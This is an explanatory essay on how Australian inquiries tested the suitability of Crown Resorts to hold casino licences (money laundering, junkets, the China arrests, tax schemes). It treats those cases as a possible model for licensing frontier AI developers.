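# Casino suitability inquiries and the licensing of frontier AI developers

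## What a casino licence requires and why "suitability" is tested

A casino licence is a government's permission to run a business that the law otherwise forbids. In Australia, and in the American states whose laws Australia borrowed, a company can get a licence only if the regulator judges it "suitable", which means roughly that it is honest, solvent, competent and not working with criminals. The company must stay suitable for as long as it holds the licence, so it can lose the licence because of how its owners and managers behave, even if its games are fair. Between 2019 and 2024, Australian inquiries found the country's two largest casino companies, Crown and Star, unsuitable. Their cases bear on whether governments should license the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and whether a similar test would work for those companies.

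### Why governments license casinos

In 2021 Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, led a royal commission into Crown's Melbourne casino. A royal commission is an Australian public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents. *History of gambling regulation in Victoria*, which is part of Finkelstein's report, says that the state prohibits gambling unless Parliament has specifically legalised it, and that for years it resisted legalising casinos. In 1982 the government asked Xavier Connor, a former federal judge, whether to legalise them. Connor advised against it, but wrote that if the state did want casinos, it would need strict, "even draconian", control, with an owner of integrity and a government inspectorate of honest and capable people. Connor added that control can fail through corruption, or because honest inspectors are incompetent.

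By 1990 Victoria was short of money. A new premier, Joan Kirner, announced that the state would legalise casinos and poker machines, partly for the jobs and tax and partly to keep the money that Victorians were spending on machines in New South Wales. The government brought Connor back to design the controls, although Connor still thought Victoria would be better off without casinos and had no real confidence that the state could keep crime out in the long term.

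Crime was the main worry because a casino turns large amounts of cash into chips and back again, which can help disguise illegal money. Junkets, which are businesses that casinos pay to bring in wealthy gamblers, add to the risk because they often lend the gamblers money and collect their debts. Regulators differ over who should vet these businesses, according to the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Best practice in gambling regulation*. Singapore and New Jersey license junket operators and check their character. Nevada only registers them, but it also forbids them to lend to players or take a share of players' actual winnings. In Victoria, a state official had to approve each junket organiser from 1996, and the police had to investigate each application from 1999. In 2003 Parliament made the casino responsible for vetting instead. The Victorian Parliament's *Casino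 Control Act 1991* (1991) now prohibits junkets altogether.

The 1991 Act did not expressly mention problem gambling, although it barred the casino from lending to most players and from enticing people in. Parliament gave the regulator the objective of fostering responsible gambling in 2000, replacing an earlier objective of promoting tourism, employment and economic development. The economic aim remains among the purposes of the Act, and the state still has a large stake in the casino's success. In 2014 Victoria extended Crown's licence to 2050 in a deal worth up to $910 million to the state.

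*Licensing*, a draft chapter on internet gambling by the American gaming lawyer Cabot, gives the usual reason for licensing casinos instead of only punishing those that break the law. Licensing keeps people out of an industry before they can do damage, so it amounts to a prediction of how an applicant will behave. Cabot thinks it is most valuable where the licensee holds a position of trust, the public is vulnerable, violations are hard to detect, and punishment afterwards does little good. The chapter's example is an online poker site where insiders could see the other players' cards and took millions of dollars before anyone stopped them. One drawback, Cabot says, is that expensive licensing keeps competitors out, so existing firms can charge more and innovate less.

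### A privilege the state can withdraw

Casino law treats the licence as a favour that the state may take back. New Jersey's *Casino Control Act* calls taking part in casino operations "a revocable privilege" that depends on the holder's continued qualification and active help to the regulator. The legislature wrote that it meant to prevent anyone from acquiring a property right in a licence. A government that cancels a property right may have to pay for it. Victoria's Act also has a section headed "Licence not personal property" and another denying any right to compensation for cancellation.

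When Victoria's regulator let Crown keep its Melbourne licence in 2024, its chair, Fran Thorn, still spoke of "the privilege of an exclusive licence", according to InterGame's *VGCCC gives Crown Melbourne green light*. But Parliament ratified a management agreement between the state and the operator that prevails over the Act wherever the two conflict, and in a 2014 deal the government promised Crown what it called "regulatory certainty". Once a government has sold such assurances, a licence can be much harder to revoke, even though the statute allows it.

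### What the test asks

Finkelstein traces the suitability requirement to Nevada, whose gaming commission adopted it as organised crime gained influence in the state's casinos. The royal commission's comparison of foreign laws dates its adoption to 1975. Nevada otherwise left casinos fairly free. New Jersey, where voters approved casinos for Atlantic City in 1976, went much further. Cabot told a later Australian inquiry that New Jersey's regulators tried to control virtually everything, down to "the colour of the carpet". Queensland based its 1983 casino law largely on New Jersey's, but left nearly every important decision to a minister. Connor recommended Queensland's Act as the model for Victoria, but with an independent regulator instead of a minister. Victoria passed its Casino Control Act in 1991, when New South Wales was preparing an almost identical bill.

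Under section 9 of the Victorian Act, the regulator may grant a licence only if it is satisfied that the applicant and each of its associates is "a suitable person" to be involved in running a casino. An associate (a "close associate" in New South Wales) is a person or company with enough ownership of, or influence over, a licensee that it must be suitable too. The Act does not define "suitable person". It lists matters that the regulator must consider, which David Habersberger, a barrister who later became a judge, summarised for the regulator in the 1990s. They come to this:

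- whether the operator and its associates are of good repute, having regard to character, honesty and integrity
- whether their financial background is sound and stable
- whether the operator has a satisfactory ownership or corporate structure
- whether it has adequate financial resources and sufficiently experienced staff
- whether it has the business ability to maintain a successful casino
- whether it has business ties to people of bad repute or with unsatisfactory sources of money
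- whether each relevant officer is suitable for the job they hold

The financial criteria serve the same purpose as the moral ones, because a casino that runs short of money may cut corners or look for capital from criminals.

Susan Crennan, another barrister who later became a judge, advised the regulator in 1997 that a suitable person is both "fit and proper" and "operationally capable". The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Suitability and public interest* reprints both opinions. On Crennan's reading, the regulator must be satisfied that nothing reflects adversely on the operator's fitness to run a casino. Good repute covers both what people think of the operator and the reputation it deserves. The regulator should therefore look into rumours, but it cannot fairly give weight to a rumour with no basis in fact.

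For a definition of "character", Australian inquiries went back to New Jersey, whose casino commission had to decide in 1981 whether to license Bally's, a maker of gambling machines that wanted its own casino. In the decision, published in a law journal as the New Jersey Casino Control Commission's *In the Matters of the Application of Bally's Park Place, Inc* (1982), the commissioners admitted that character is elusive, that outsiders can know it only through a person's words and deeds, and that it can change. They nevertheless defined it as "the sum total of an individual's attributes", a thread of good or bad intention running through a person's whole life, and said they would concentrate on trustworthiness, honesty, integrity and candour. The commission's *A Brief History of the Casino Control Commission* records that Bally's had to remove executives whom the commissioners found unsuitable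 before it could have its licence.

A definition based on a lifetime's experience fits a person better than a company. Regulators in Massachusetts reason that a company has no character apart from that of the people who lead it. Patricia Bergin, the former judge who investigated Crown for New South Wales, took a similar view in 2021, reasoning that a company's suitability can "ebb and flow" as its directors and managers change, and that it may recover by removing the wrongdoers, provided they keep no influence over the business. Finkelstein thought this too narrow and, in the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Suitability and the public interest*, sided with Elise Bant, a law professor who argued that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and patterns of behaviour. If those tolerate wrongdoing, new directors will not cure it. This makes it harder for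 a company to become suitable again. Finkelstein accepted that Crown Melbourne's new directors and managers were honest and skilled, but still found the company unsuitable.

### Newcomers and sitting licensees

In law the test for an applicant and the test for an existing operator are nearly the same, as Crennan and Habersberger both advised. The evidence is very different. With an applicant, the regulator has only a past to go on. It looks for warning signs such as misleading a licensing authority, refusing to cooperate with an investigation, criminal conduct or a record of breaking regulations, and it guesses at the future from those. A sitting licensee has been running the casino, often for decades, so the regulator can look at how it has used the licence. For that case Finkelstein proposed a list of norms. A casino operator must:

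- obey the law
- act honestly
- deter illegal and immoral behaviour in the casino
- not exploit the people who come to gamble
- take active measures to minimise gambling harm
- cooperate fully and candidly with the regulator and the government

An operator that breaks one of these is, in Finkelstein's words, "on the road to unsuitability", and one that has broken most of them is unsuitable. Victoria's regulator, the VGCCC, used almost the same list in its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024) on Crown Melbourne. By then the law required it to be "clearly satisfied" of the company's suitability, which the commissioners took to mean that they must actually be persuaded.

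A sitting licensee must also be reviewed periodically, at least every three years under the 1991 Act and at least every five after a 2005 amendment. New South Wales considered dropping its own reviews, on the reasonable argument that a regulator able to find an operator unsuitable at a review would already have known the facts and started to remove the licence. This assumes that the regulator knows what the operator is doing. Victoria's regulator completed reviews in 2013 and 2018, during what Finkelstein later described as more than a decade of misconduct at Crown Melbourne, and the casino kept its licence both times.

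Suitability is also distinct from the "public interest", a second ground on which Victoria can cancel a licence. In the Act, that phrase refers only to public confidence and trust in the "credibility, integrity and stability of casino operations", so it does not let the regulator weigh jobs, tax and gambling harm together. Habersberger called this "quite restricted" and pointed out that the regulator must ask whether this particular operator's licence should continue, not whether Victoria should have a casino. Crennan added that the confidence must be that of the local public, judged by local standards. An unsuitable operator can lose its licence without any finding on the public interest, so Finkelstein made none. To keep its licence in 2024, Crown Melbourne had to satisfy the regulator on both suitability and the public interest.

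### The regulators and the inquiries

Each Australian state licenses its own casinos. Victoria has repeatedly renamed and merged its regulator. The Victorian Casino Control Authority, a specialist body, became the Victorian Casino and Gaming Authority in 1994, the Victorian Commission for Gambling Regulation in 2004 and the Victorian Commission for Gambling and Liquor Regulation (VCGLR) in 2012, taking on more industries over time. In August 2021, while the royal commission was still under way, the government announced that the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC) would replace the VCGLR and deal only with gambling. It called regulating gambling and liquor together a "failed experiment".

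In New South Wales, the Independent Liquor and Gaming Authority oversaw casinos until 2022, when the NSW Independent Casino Commission took over. Bergin had recommended a dedicated body of this kind, according to an appendix to the report of the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence. Western Australia's regulator was the Gaming and Wagering Commission, and Queensland's was the Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation. Both still had those names after the inquiries in their states had reported.

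Bergin's inquiry came first. According to a summary of the *Report of the Inquiry under section 143 of the Casino Control Act*, it examined, among other things, allegations that Crown had laundered money, broken gambling laws and worked with junket operators linked to drug traffickers and organised crime. The findings prompted Victoria to appoint Finkelstein; the Australian policy library APO gives the dates in its entry *Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence*. Western Australia set up its own inquiry within two weeks, and the Western Australian Government (2023) described its course when responding to that inquiry's findings.

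| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | New South Wales opens Bergin's inquiry into Crown |
| 1 February 2021 | Bergin reports that Crown is unsuitable to hold its Sydney licence |
| 22 February 2021 | Victoria appoints a royal commission into Crown Melbourne |
| 5 March 2021 | Western Australia sets up the Perth Casino Royal Commission |
| 26 October 2021 | Victoria's Parliament receives Finkelstein's report, which finds Crown Melbourne unsuitable |
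| 24 March 2022 | Western Australia's Parliament receives the Perth report, which finds Crown unsuitable there too |
| 2022 | An inquiry in New South Wales finds Star unsuitable; after a separate review, Queensland's government reaches the same view |
| March 2024 | The VGCCC decides that Crown Melbourne is suitable again |
| 2024 | A second New South Wales inquiry again finds Star unsuitable |

### Why the comparison with AI arises

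Some legislators and researchers have proposed licensing frontier AI developers, the small number of powerful companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Cabot's conditions for a useful licence seem to apply to these companies fairly well. An official can test a finished model, but tests only sample its behaviour, and much of what matters for safety, such as what the staff warned about and what the company left out of its reports, stays inside the firm. The proposals cover both model approval and developer licences. Model approval is permission to train or release a particular AI system, which a regulator grants based on tests of that system. A developer licence is permission for a company to build frontier AI at all, and it could depend on the company's conduct. Casino law has both kinds of permission. New Jersey approves each new game "after an appropriate test or experimental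 period", and Victoria's Act has separate sections on approving games and gaming equipment, while the suitability test applies to the company that runs them. A casino operator that lied to its regulator could lose its licence even if every game on its floor had been approved, and an AI company would be in the same position under a developer licence modelled on casino law.

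## Crown in Sydney: the Bergin inquiry, 2019 to 2021

Crown Resorts ran casinos in Melbourne and Perth and was building a third in Sydney, at Barangaroo, when New South Wales began to question its suitability. The state's regulator, the Independent Liquor and Gaming Authority, had approved Crown in 2014, so Patricia Bergin had to decide whether the company was still suitable. Because the Sydney company had not yet taken any bets, almost all the evidence concerned the rest of the group's conduct in Melbourne, Perth and China.

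### A share sale and a series of news reports

On 30 May 2019 CPH, businessman James Packer's private company, agreed to sell 19.99 per cent of Crown to Melco, which owns casinos in Macau and the Philippines. CPH held about 46 per cent of Crown at the time. Melco took half the shares on 6 June and told the regulator that it wanted seats on Crown's boards and would apply to become a close associate. The regulator began to look into Melco's suitability, according to *The Bergin Inquiry*, by the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence.

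The sale also conflicted with a promise Crown had made to get its Sydney licence. Crown had undertaken to do everything in its power to keep Stanley Ho, a casino magnate with reported links to organised crime, from acquiring any interest in the company. Ho had no criminal conviction, but the government was worried enough to name his associated companies in the agreement. One of them owned about a fifth of the company that controlled Melco, so the deal gave it an indirect stake in Crown. That stake would have been roughly 2 per cent if the whole sale had gone through. Two Crown directors worked on the deal for Packer's side, and Bergin found that neither had considered the promise.

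From 27 July 2019, the Nine Network, *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* made the allegations that Bergin later examined. Crown's board published a strong denial. On 14 August the regulator set up the inquiry, with the powers of a royal commission.

Journalists, not the regulator, uncovered the main allegations, and some of the claims had already been on television in 2014 and 2017. After one of those broadcasts, the regulator looked into the alleged links between junkets and organised crime but could not verify them.

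### Nineteen arrests in China

By 2011 China was Crown's largest market for wealthy foreign gamblers, and by 2014 about 20 of Crown's sales staff lived there. Most worked from home, and some used an unmarked office in a rented flat in Guangzhou, although Crown had no licence to do business in mainland China. Rowen Craigie, Crown's chief executive until 2017, accepted at the inquiry that the office was an attempt to hide the operation from the Chinese authorities.

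Chinese law forbids gathering a crowd to gamble for profit, which includes organising ten or more citizens to gamble abroad in return for kickbacks. Crown's executives thought their staff were safe as long as no single trip reached ten people and the commissions came from Crown and not from the gamblers. Their lawyers advised that a court was unlikely to convict ordinary employees. Stefan Albouy, a senior executive, pointed out in 2013 that this missed the danger, because the police could detain the staff whether or not a court would convict them. The warnings became more specific over the next two years:

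- In March 2014 an executive passed on inside information that arrests were coming and advised taking all staff out of China for a month. Crown seems only to have asked them to collect gambling debts sooner.
- In August 2014 Michael Chen, who oversaw the China staff from Hong Kong, offered his superiors a choice between lowering their targets and "doubling-down", which he said carried much more risk. The business kept its aggressive targets.
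- In February 2015 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on foreign casinos that recruited Chinese gamblers. Competitors pulled their teams out. Crown left its own staff in place and took its logo off the jets that carried its high rollers, while executives based elsewhere avoided travelling to China.
- In June 2015 the police arrested employees of South Korean casinos, and in July they questioned two of Crown's. When the police asked one of the two for a letter confirming his job, Crown supplied one that described a hotel and resort company and did not mention casinos.

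On 13 and 14 October 2016 Chinese police raided the homes of Crown's staff and arrested 19 people. Sixteen of them received prison sentences of nine or ten months.

In March 2015 a risk consultancy told Crown that it still seemed prudent to keep marketing quietly to small groups. Because of the legal advice, Bergin did not accept the allegation that Crown knew its staff were breaking Chinese law. She also rejected a claim that Crown had told them to lie about where they worked. But she found that Crown had exposed its staff to detention, put sales ahead of their welfare and told them to carry on "under the radar".

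The board knew little of this. Barry Felstead, who ran Crown's Australian resorts, told Michael Johnston, a director of both Crown and CPH, that police had questioned an employee. He did not tell his boss, Craigie, or the risk committee. Even after the arrests, Crown never properly analysed what had gone wrong, because its lawyers advised against it during a class action. In June 2019 the board received a draft investigation report from Victoria's regulator that criticised Felstead. The board asked for his explanation but never got it, and let him help prepare a report to the directors on the same events.

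### The Southbank and Riverbank accounts

Bergin's findings on money laundering in the State of NSW's *Inquiry under section 143 of the Casino Control Act 1992 (NSW)* (2021) concerned two Crown subsidiaries, Southbank Investments and Riverbank Investments, which did little except hold bank accounts. Crown used the accounts to give foreign gamblers "privacy", presumably because some customers did not want a casino's name in their bank records. Victoria's regulator had agreed to this in 2001 on condition that it received quarterly details of the deposits, but Crown soon gave it only totals of assets and liabilities.

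A customer, or someone paying on the customer's behalf, deposited money in one of the accounts and quoted the customer's Crown number. Casino cashiers then credited the customer, and Crown periodically moved the balance into its main accounts. More than $500 million passed through the two companies in 2019.

Launderers often split cash into many deposits, each small enough to avoid the reports that banks must make on large ones. This practice, called structuring, was easy to see in the bank statements, and Bergin thought that spotting it took only a basic knowledge of the warning signs. But many cashiers added the deposits together and entered one total in Crown's customer database, so ten deposits of $9,000 could appear as a single deposit of $90,000. The staff who were supposed to look for money laundering checked the database, not the statements.

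The bank ANZ warned Crown in January 2014 about cash deposits into the Riverbank account. Ken Barton, then Crown's chief financial officer, and Joshua Preston, a senior lawyer who later became Crown Melbourne's compliance officer for money laundering, met ANZ that year, but neither had the statements reviewed. Another bank, ASB, closed accounts in 2017 over money laundering, and the Commonwealth Bank gave notice in October 2019 that it would close those that remained.

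In August 2019 newspapers reported that federal police believed criminals had chosen these accounts because they expected nobody to look closely. Even then, no director asked whether anyone had read the statements. Crown's anti-money-laundering manager, Ms Lane, read some of them and proposed a full review by either the accounting firm Grant Thornton or a larger internal team. Preston refused, partly because lawyers had advised that the results would not be legally privileged, so the inquiry could obtain them. He had already assured colleagues, without looking at the accounts himself, that the company's ordinary controls covered them.

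Bergin learned of Lane's proposal only in November 2020, after the witnesses had finished testifying. She found out because Crown's company secretary worried that the company had failed to hand over documents. By then Crown had hired Grant Thornton after all. On the 58th of 60 days of hearings, Crown conceded that money laundering had probably occurred. It later told the Victorian royal commission that it had facilitated the laundering "inadvertently".

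Crown's lawyers limited Grant Thornton to the two accounts, and nobody questioned the firm's accountants at the hearings, so the inquiry could not tell whether criminals had used other accounts. AUSTRAC, the federal agency that combats money laundering and terrorism financing, would not let Crown show Bergin its reports of suspicious transactions. She therefore assumed that Crown had made all the reports it should have. This assumption favoured Crown, but it also implied that a casino could meet its reporting duties and still let criminals use its accounts for years. AUSTRAC did not pass the reports to the casino regulators, who apparently knew nothing of them.

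### Junkets

Between 2012 and 2020 Crown dealt with several junket operators who had links to triads, the Chinese organised crime groups. The most important was Suncity, which had its own room at the Melbourne casino, where until 2018 people could make very large cash transactions outside Crown's control. Crown's background checks had found reports that Suncity's owner, a Mr Chau, might have triad connections. In a 2018 assessment Crown decided to keep dealing with him. It dismissed the reports as media speculation and cited the size of his business, the absence of charges against him and his police clearance from Macau. Several directors told Bergin that this decision had been wrong.

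Crown's best argument was that every large Australian casino, including Star in Sydney, dealt with the same junket operators, and that no regulator had told any casino to stop. Bergin gave this some weight. The state's rules left vetting to the casinos, so one that turned away a suspect junket would lose the business to a less careful rival. She also noted that the reassurance was circular, since each casino took the others' dealings with an operator as a sign that he was respectable. But she thought casinos had been asking for the wrong kind of proof, because the law is meant to keep criminals out, and a casino that waits for evidence strong enough for a criminal court will let many in.

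Crown suspended its junket business in August 2020. In November it said it would end the business permanently unless the junket operators were licensed or approved by regulators in every state where Crown operated.

### Why Bergin found Crown unsuitable

Bergin held that the money laundering alone made Crown and its Sydney subsidiary unsuitable. She thought the China arrests might not have been enough on their own, given the changes Crown had promised, and that the junkets might have been enough if Crown had not given them up.

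Bergin takes good character to mean having high standards and acting on them under pressure. Poor corporate governance does not automatically make a casino company unsuitable, since the company may be able to fix it. But the company must be able to keep criminals out, and the regulator must be able to believe the company when it says it can.

Crown argued that it had already fixed these problems by closing the accounts, leaving China and dropping junkets. Bergin welcomed the reforms but gave them limited weight, mainly because of their timing. The Commonwealth Bank had closed the accounts over Barton's objections. Crown suspended junkets only after the hearings had turned to them. The board took its first anti-money-laundering training, a one-hour online course, 13 months after the newspaper reports. Bergin distinguished admitting a failure in the witness box from finding one without an inquiry,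 and she saw no sign that Crown could do the second.

This standard is demanding because a company under investigation nearly always reforms under pressure. Lane's proposal is the best evidence that Bergin was right to apply it. In August 2019 Crown had the chance to examine the accounts itself, but Preston turned it down without telling the board. Bergin thought the outcome might have been quite different if Crown had accepted.

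### An owner without an office

Bergin's "ebb and flow" reasoning covered anyone who influences a company's affairs, as well as its directors and managers. This mattered because Packer, a former chairman, had left the board. CPH had fewer directors on the board than it was entitled to appoint, and Packer cited this as evidence of the board's independence. Bergin concluded that Packer still held the real power, because of his personality and because Crown's managers were too compliant.

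Packer exercised his influence partly through Johnston, whom he placed in the management of the high-roller business. Felstead sent reports from China to Johnston and Packer, bypassing the chief executive and the board. Two agreements, a Services Agreement and a Controlling Shareholder Protocol, made this easier until Crown ended them in October 2020. The reports did not necessarily keep Packer well informed, because Felstead mostly sent him financial figures and did not tell him that police had questioned an employee. A dominant owner could therefore push for sales through an informal channel that left out the bad news, while the board, which was supposed to set limits on risk, heard even less. Bergin thought Packer's intentions were good but the consequences "rather disastrous". Packer accepted some responsibility for the aggressive sales culture.

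The existing law was poorly suited to this kind of influence. It counted a shareholder as a close associate only if the shareholder could exercise "significant influence" over the casino business, but it did not define that term. In August 2019 Melco had argued that it had no such influence. Bergin recommended that the definition of close associate cover every company in the licensee's group, its directors and officers, anyone holding 10 per cent or more, and anyone else the regulator named.

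She also proposed that nobody should acquire, hold or transfer 10 per cent or more of a casino licensee or its parent without the regulator's prior approval. Star was already under a similar rule. An approved owner could hold more than 10 per cent, although the proposal is sometimes described as a cap. CPH, which still had more than a third of Crown after Melco's purchase, would have had time to seek approval or reduce its stake.

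### What Crown and the state had to change

Bergin did not recommend cancelling the licence. She left that decision to the regulator and set out what Crown would need to do, at the least, to become suitable:

- have all its accounts audited for signs of criminal money, beyond the two that Grant Thornton had examined
- pay for an independent monitor, chosen by the regulator, to check its reforms
- satisfy the regulator that Packer could no longer steer the company from outside, for example by needing approval for any new arrangement with him or CPH
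- restructure its boards, since Bergin doubted that Crown could become suitable while Barton, Johnston or another director, Andrew Demetriou, remained
- put its commitments into a legally enforceable form, possibly including its promise about junkets
- train its directors in money laundering and company governance

Bergin decided against removing the whole board, because the regulator also had to consider the survival of a public company. The regulator would have to judge the company as a whole, and completing any one step would not be enough.

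The regulator also needed rebuilding. When Bergin reported, it was a part-time board of eight that met monthly, also dealt with pubs and clubs, and had no staff of its own. Government employees with other duties did its work, and the state had removed the specialist inspectors from Sydney's casino in 2015. Bergin recommended a dedicated commission with its own staff, the standing powers of a royal commission, and funding from a levy on the casinos. No agreement between the government and a casino would be able to limit the commission's power over the licence. Companies would have to prove their suitability by "clear and convincing evidence" to get a licence and to keep one. Each casino would pay for an auditor, who would have to report any suspected breach to the commission immediately, at the same time as to the casino. Her report went further on junkets than Crown had and recommended a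 complete ban.

New South Wales could insist on changes without closing a working casino. In November 2020, before Bergin had finished, the regulator refused Crown's request to begin limited gambling at Barangaroo the next month. The hotel and shops opened in December without it, in a complex that had cost A$2.2 billion, according to the BBC's *Crown Resorts*. The state released Bergin's findings on 9 February 2021, as The New Daily's *Crown Resorts ‘not suitable’ to hold Sydney casino licence* (2021) reported that day. By then Crown had a finished casino in Sydney that it could not use. Its casinos in Melbourne and Perth, where the accounts and the junkets had operated, were already open.

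## Crown in Melbourne: unfit, but allowed to stay open, 2021 to 2024

Patricia Bergin had examined the Melbourne casino only to judge a company that wanted to open another one in Sydney. Three weeks after she reported, Victoria set up a royal commission under Ray Finkelstein. It started from two of her findings, that Crown had let money laundering go on through a subsidiary's bank account and had let junket operators linked to organised crime bring in gamblers. The commission investigated whether the misconduct went further and found that it did. In the *Overview* of the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, Finkelstein called Crown Melbourne's conduct "disgraceful", his shorthand for a mixture of illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative behaviour.

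### Tax, hotel bills and plastic picks

From 2011 Crown reduced its Victorian casino tax by deducting amounts that its in-house and outside lawyers had said were not, or probably not, deductible. It hid the nature of the deductions from the regulator because it feared getting caught, and the scheme continued until the royal commission exposed it. By October 2021 Crown had paid back more than A$61.5 million in tax and interest, and Finkelstein thought it probably owed more.

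Another scheme helped wealthy Chinese gamblers get around their country's limits on taking money abroad. Between 2012 and 2016 the Crown Towers Hotel, part of the casino complex, billed them for gambling money as if it were for hotel services. The gambler paid with a China Union Pay bank card and received a voucher. According to SBS, the gambler then went with a Crown host to the casino's cashiers and exchanged it for cash or chips. Hotel employees falsified documents on their superiors' orders. Finkelstein put the total at up to A$160 million. He concluded that the scheme broke Australian and Chinese law and probably allowed money laundering. Victoria's regulator later estimated that Crown had earned more than A$32 million from it.

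Finkelstein thought Crown's treatment of problem gamblers was perhaps the most damning discovery. For years the company had advertised its approach to them as the world's best. Its code of conduct required staff to step in when a customer showed signs of harm, but they consistently failed to, and some people gambled for more than 24 hours without a break, according to the VGCCC (2022). Many of the hosts who looked after regular customers encouraged some to keep gambling, knowing they could not afford to. The commission heard from people whose lives gambling had ruined, and Finkelstein thought some of them might have been better off if staff had followed the code.

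A smaller episode shows how narrowly Crown interpreted instructions. It let players wedge plastic picks into gaming machines so that the machines played continuously, an especially harmful way to gamble. The regulator ordered it to stop. In an interview by Planzer (2025), *How a ‘disgraceful’ casino was rebuilt*, Andrew Scott, the deputy chair of the VGCCC, recalled that Crown agreed to stop handing out picks with its own logo but argued that the order did not cover other objects that did the same job. It kept making this argument for a time after the royal commission had reported.

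Money laundering also went well beyond the two bank accounts that Bergin had studied. A police intelligence officer told the commission that laundering happened at the casino every day, often with cash carried in plastic bags (Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, *The powers of the regulator*, 2021). After the arrests in China, Crown let its staff keep promoting the casino in Indonesia, Malaysia, Taiwan and Singapore, knowing that they were probably breaking local law there too.

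### Judging the company as well as its people

Finkelstein thought his six norms were a better guide to an existing licensee's suitability than isolated cases of misconduct, and Crown had breached almost all six. It had broken the law, acted dishonestly, exploited vulnerable gamblers and failed to cooperate with the regulator and the government.

Finkelstein's scale is crude if taken literally, because it counts how many norms an operator has broken but not how badly it broke them. A company that broke four norms in minor ways could be a better licensee than one that broke a single norm by falsifying its accounts. This did not matter in Crown's case, because he also weighed the gravity, extent and recency of the misconduct, and all three supported the same conclusion.

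Finkelstein's account of corporate character had more practical effect. He adopted a submission by the law professor Elise Bant, which defined a company's culture as the attitudes, policies, rules and practices within it, either throughout the company or only in the part where the wrongdoing happens. A company can therefore do wrong without any one person deciding to, because its pay, reporting lines and habits push people that way. Finkelstein noted that Kenneth Hayne, who led Australia's banking royal commission, had similarly blamed misconduct in the banks on their culture, governance and pay in 2019.

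Bergin had concentrated on the people who run a company, but her approach and Finkelstein's were closer in practice than in theory, since she also wanted audits, an outside monitor and enforceable promises from Crown. At Crown Melbourne the misconduct had involved every level, from directors who did not know what was going on to hosts on the casino floor, so a new board could not be enough. The drawback of Finkelstein's approach is that a regulator can learn about a company's culture only by spending time inside it, whereas it can simply look up who sits on the board.

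### Profit, and the price of breaking the law

Finkelstein did not think anyone would ever know the whole truth about why this happened, but he named two main causes. One was that Crown put profit ahead of everything else, including staff safety and customer welfare. He accepted Bergin's finding that James Packer and the directors his company had placed on the boards were a harmful influence. But he thought it too simple, and probably unfair, to blame them alone, because many other executives thought the same way.

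The other cause, which Finkelstein considered more insidious, was the way Crown's executives thought about the law. He borrowed the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1897 idea of the "bad man", who judges a law by the penalty for breaking it and the chance of incurring that penalty. Many senior people at Crown decided whether to do something improper by asking how likely they were to be caught, and drew back only when the conduct was plainly unlawful. Crown let the overseas staff carry on, for example, because it did not think they were likely to be charged.

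The maximum fine was also very low, at A$1 million until late 2021. Crown earned more than A$32 million from the China Union Pay scheme, so if it treated fines as a business cost, the scheme would have been worth running even if a fine had been certain.

Lawyers helped Crown assess the risks of its conduct. In both the tax and the China Union Pay affairs, Crown's in-house legal team knew that the conduct was at least improper and prepared arguments to reduce the company's culpability if anyone found out. One of its lawyers wrote about the card payments in 2012, "We could argue in reply (if the matter arises)", then set out the argument. An outside lawyer, Richard Murphy, testified that his role was to help Crown understand the law, not to tell it what to do.

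Finkelstein rejected this defence, at least where the client is a company that must be of good character to keep its licence. He thought such a company's lawyers could also ask whether a plan is right, whether it is honest and whether it defeats the purpose of the law. He believed that most of the dishonourable conduct would not have occurred if Crown's lawyers had done so. This seems optimistic, because Crown went ahead with the tax deductions after its lawyers had advised that these were probably not allowed. Executives who ignored legal advice might well have ignored moral advice too.

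### Why promised reform was not enough

Crown's one real argument for keeping its licence was that it had become a different company. It had replaced most of its directors and senior managers, ended its junket business, started to repay the tax and hired consultants for a reform programme that probably began in late 2020. Finkelstein accepted all of this. He still thought it impossible to find the company suitable, for the following reasons:

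- Crown had not begun the reforms voluntarily. It acted after journalists, Bergin and then his own commission had exposed it, and by then it had no choice.
- The company's own experts said that the work was complicated and far from finished.
- The Act requires a licensee to be suitable now, so it is not enough that it "might become suitable at some future point".

He added that accepting a programme in its early stages as proof of suitability, after a decade of serious misconduct, would undermine a central part of the licensing system.

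Finkelstein accepted that a company's fitness can change. He relied on an English decision, the Knightsbridge case, about three gaming clubs whose licences the authorities had cancelled. The owners sold the clubs before the appeal, and the new owners argued that the companies had reformed. The Court of Appeal held that a court must judge fitness at the date of the hearing, so it has to consider new owners, managers and intentions. But the judges also warned that the threat of cancellation loses much of its value if owners can run a casino disgracefully, make a great deal of money and then sell the company to somebody respectable who keeps the licence. They thought that some wrongdoing is so flagrant and well known that no restructuring can restore confidence in the company.

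Finkelstein concluded from this that, to become in substance a different corporation, Crown would have to understand why it had gone wrong, remove those responsible and any influence they still had, repair its systems and culture, and change its ownership. CPH, Packer's company, held about 37 per cent of Crown Resorts, the parent company, and Finkelstein wanted the law to force that stake below 5 per cent. CPH had promised the New South Wales regulator to exert no influence for some years, but he thought its influence would still be felt for as long as it kept the shares. He also wanted most of Crown Melbourne's directors to be independent of Crown Resorts, whose commercial interests might differ from those of the casino.

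### The decision not to cancel

Finkelstein thought that, under the law as it stood, the proper response to an unsuitable operator was to cancel or suspend its licence. Xavier Connor had wanted the statute to include a power to cancel licences since 1983, but had worried that it would be less effective than it looked, because witnesses kept telling him that closing a casino would hurt tourism and jobs.

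Crown made this argument. During the hearings, lawyers for its directors wrote to the responsible minister, without sending the commission a copy, to urge the government not to cancel or suspend the licence even if Finkelstein recommended it. They warned that either step would put Crown in default on its loans, including about A$420 million of bank debt, and threaten more than 11,000 jobs. Finkelstein called the letter "chutzpah", since Crown's own dishonourable conduct had created the risk. He also thought the claims were overstated. The lawyers did not mention any talks with the lenders, although such talks had very likely taken place. The casino was lucrative, so somebody would buy it, and most of the staff would probably keep their jobs.

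He nevertheless recommended against immediate cancellation, for two reasons. He saw a real risk of serious harm to the state's economy, which the pandemic had already weakened, and to innocent third parties such as the hotels, restaurants and shops that depend on the casino's visitors. He gave less weight to the minority shareholders, because most of them had bought or kept their shares knowing about at least some of the wrongdoing. The more important reason was that he believed Crown was willing and able to reform.

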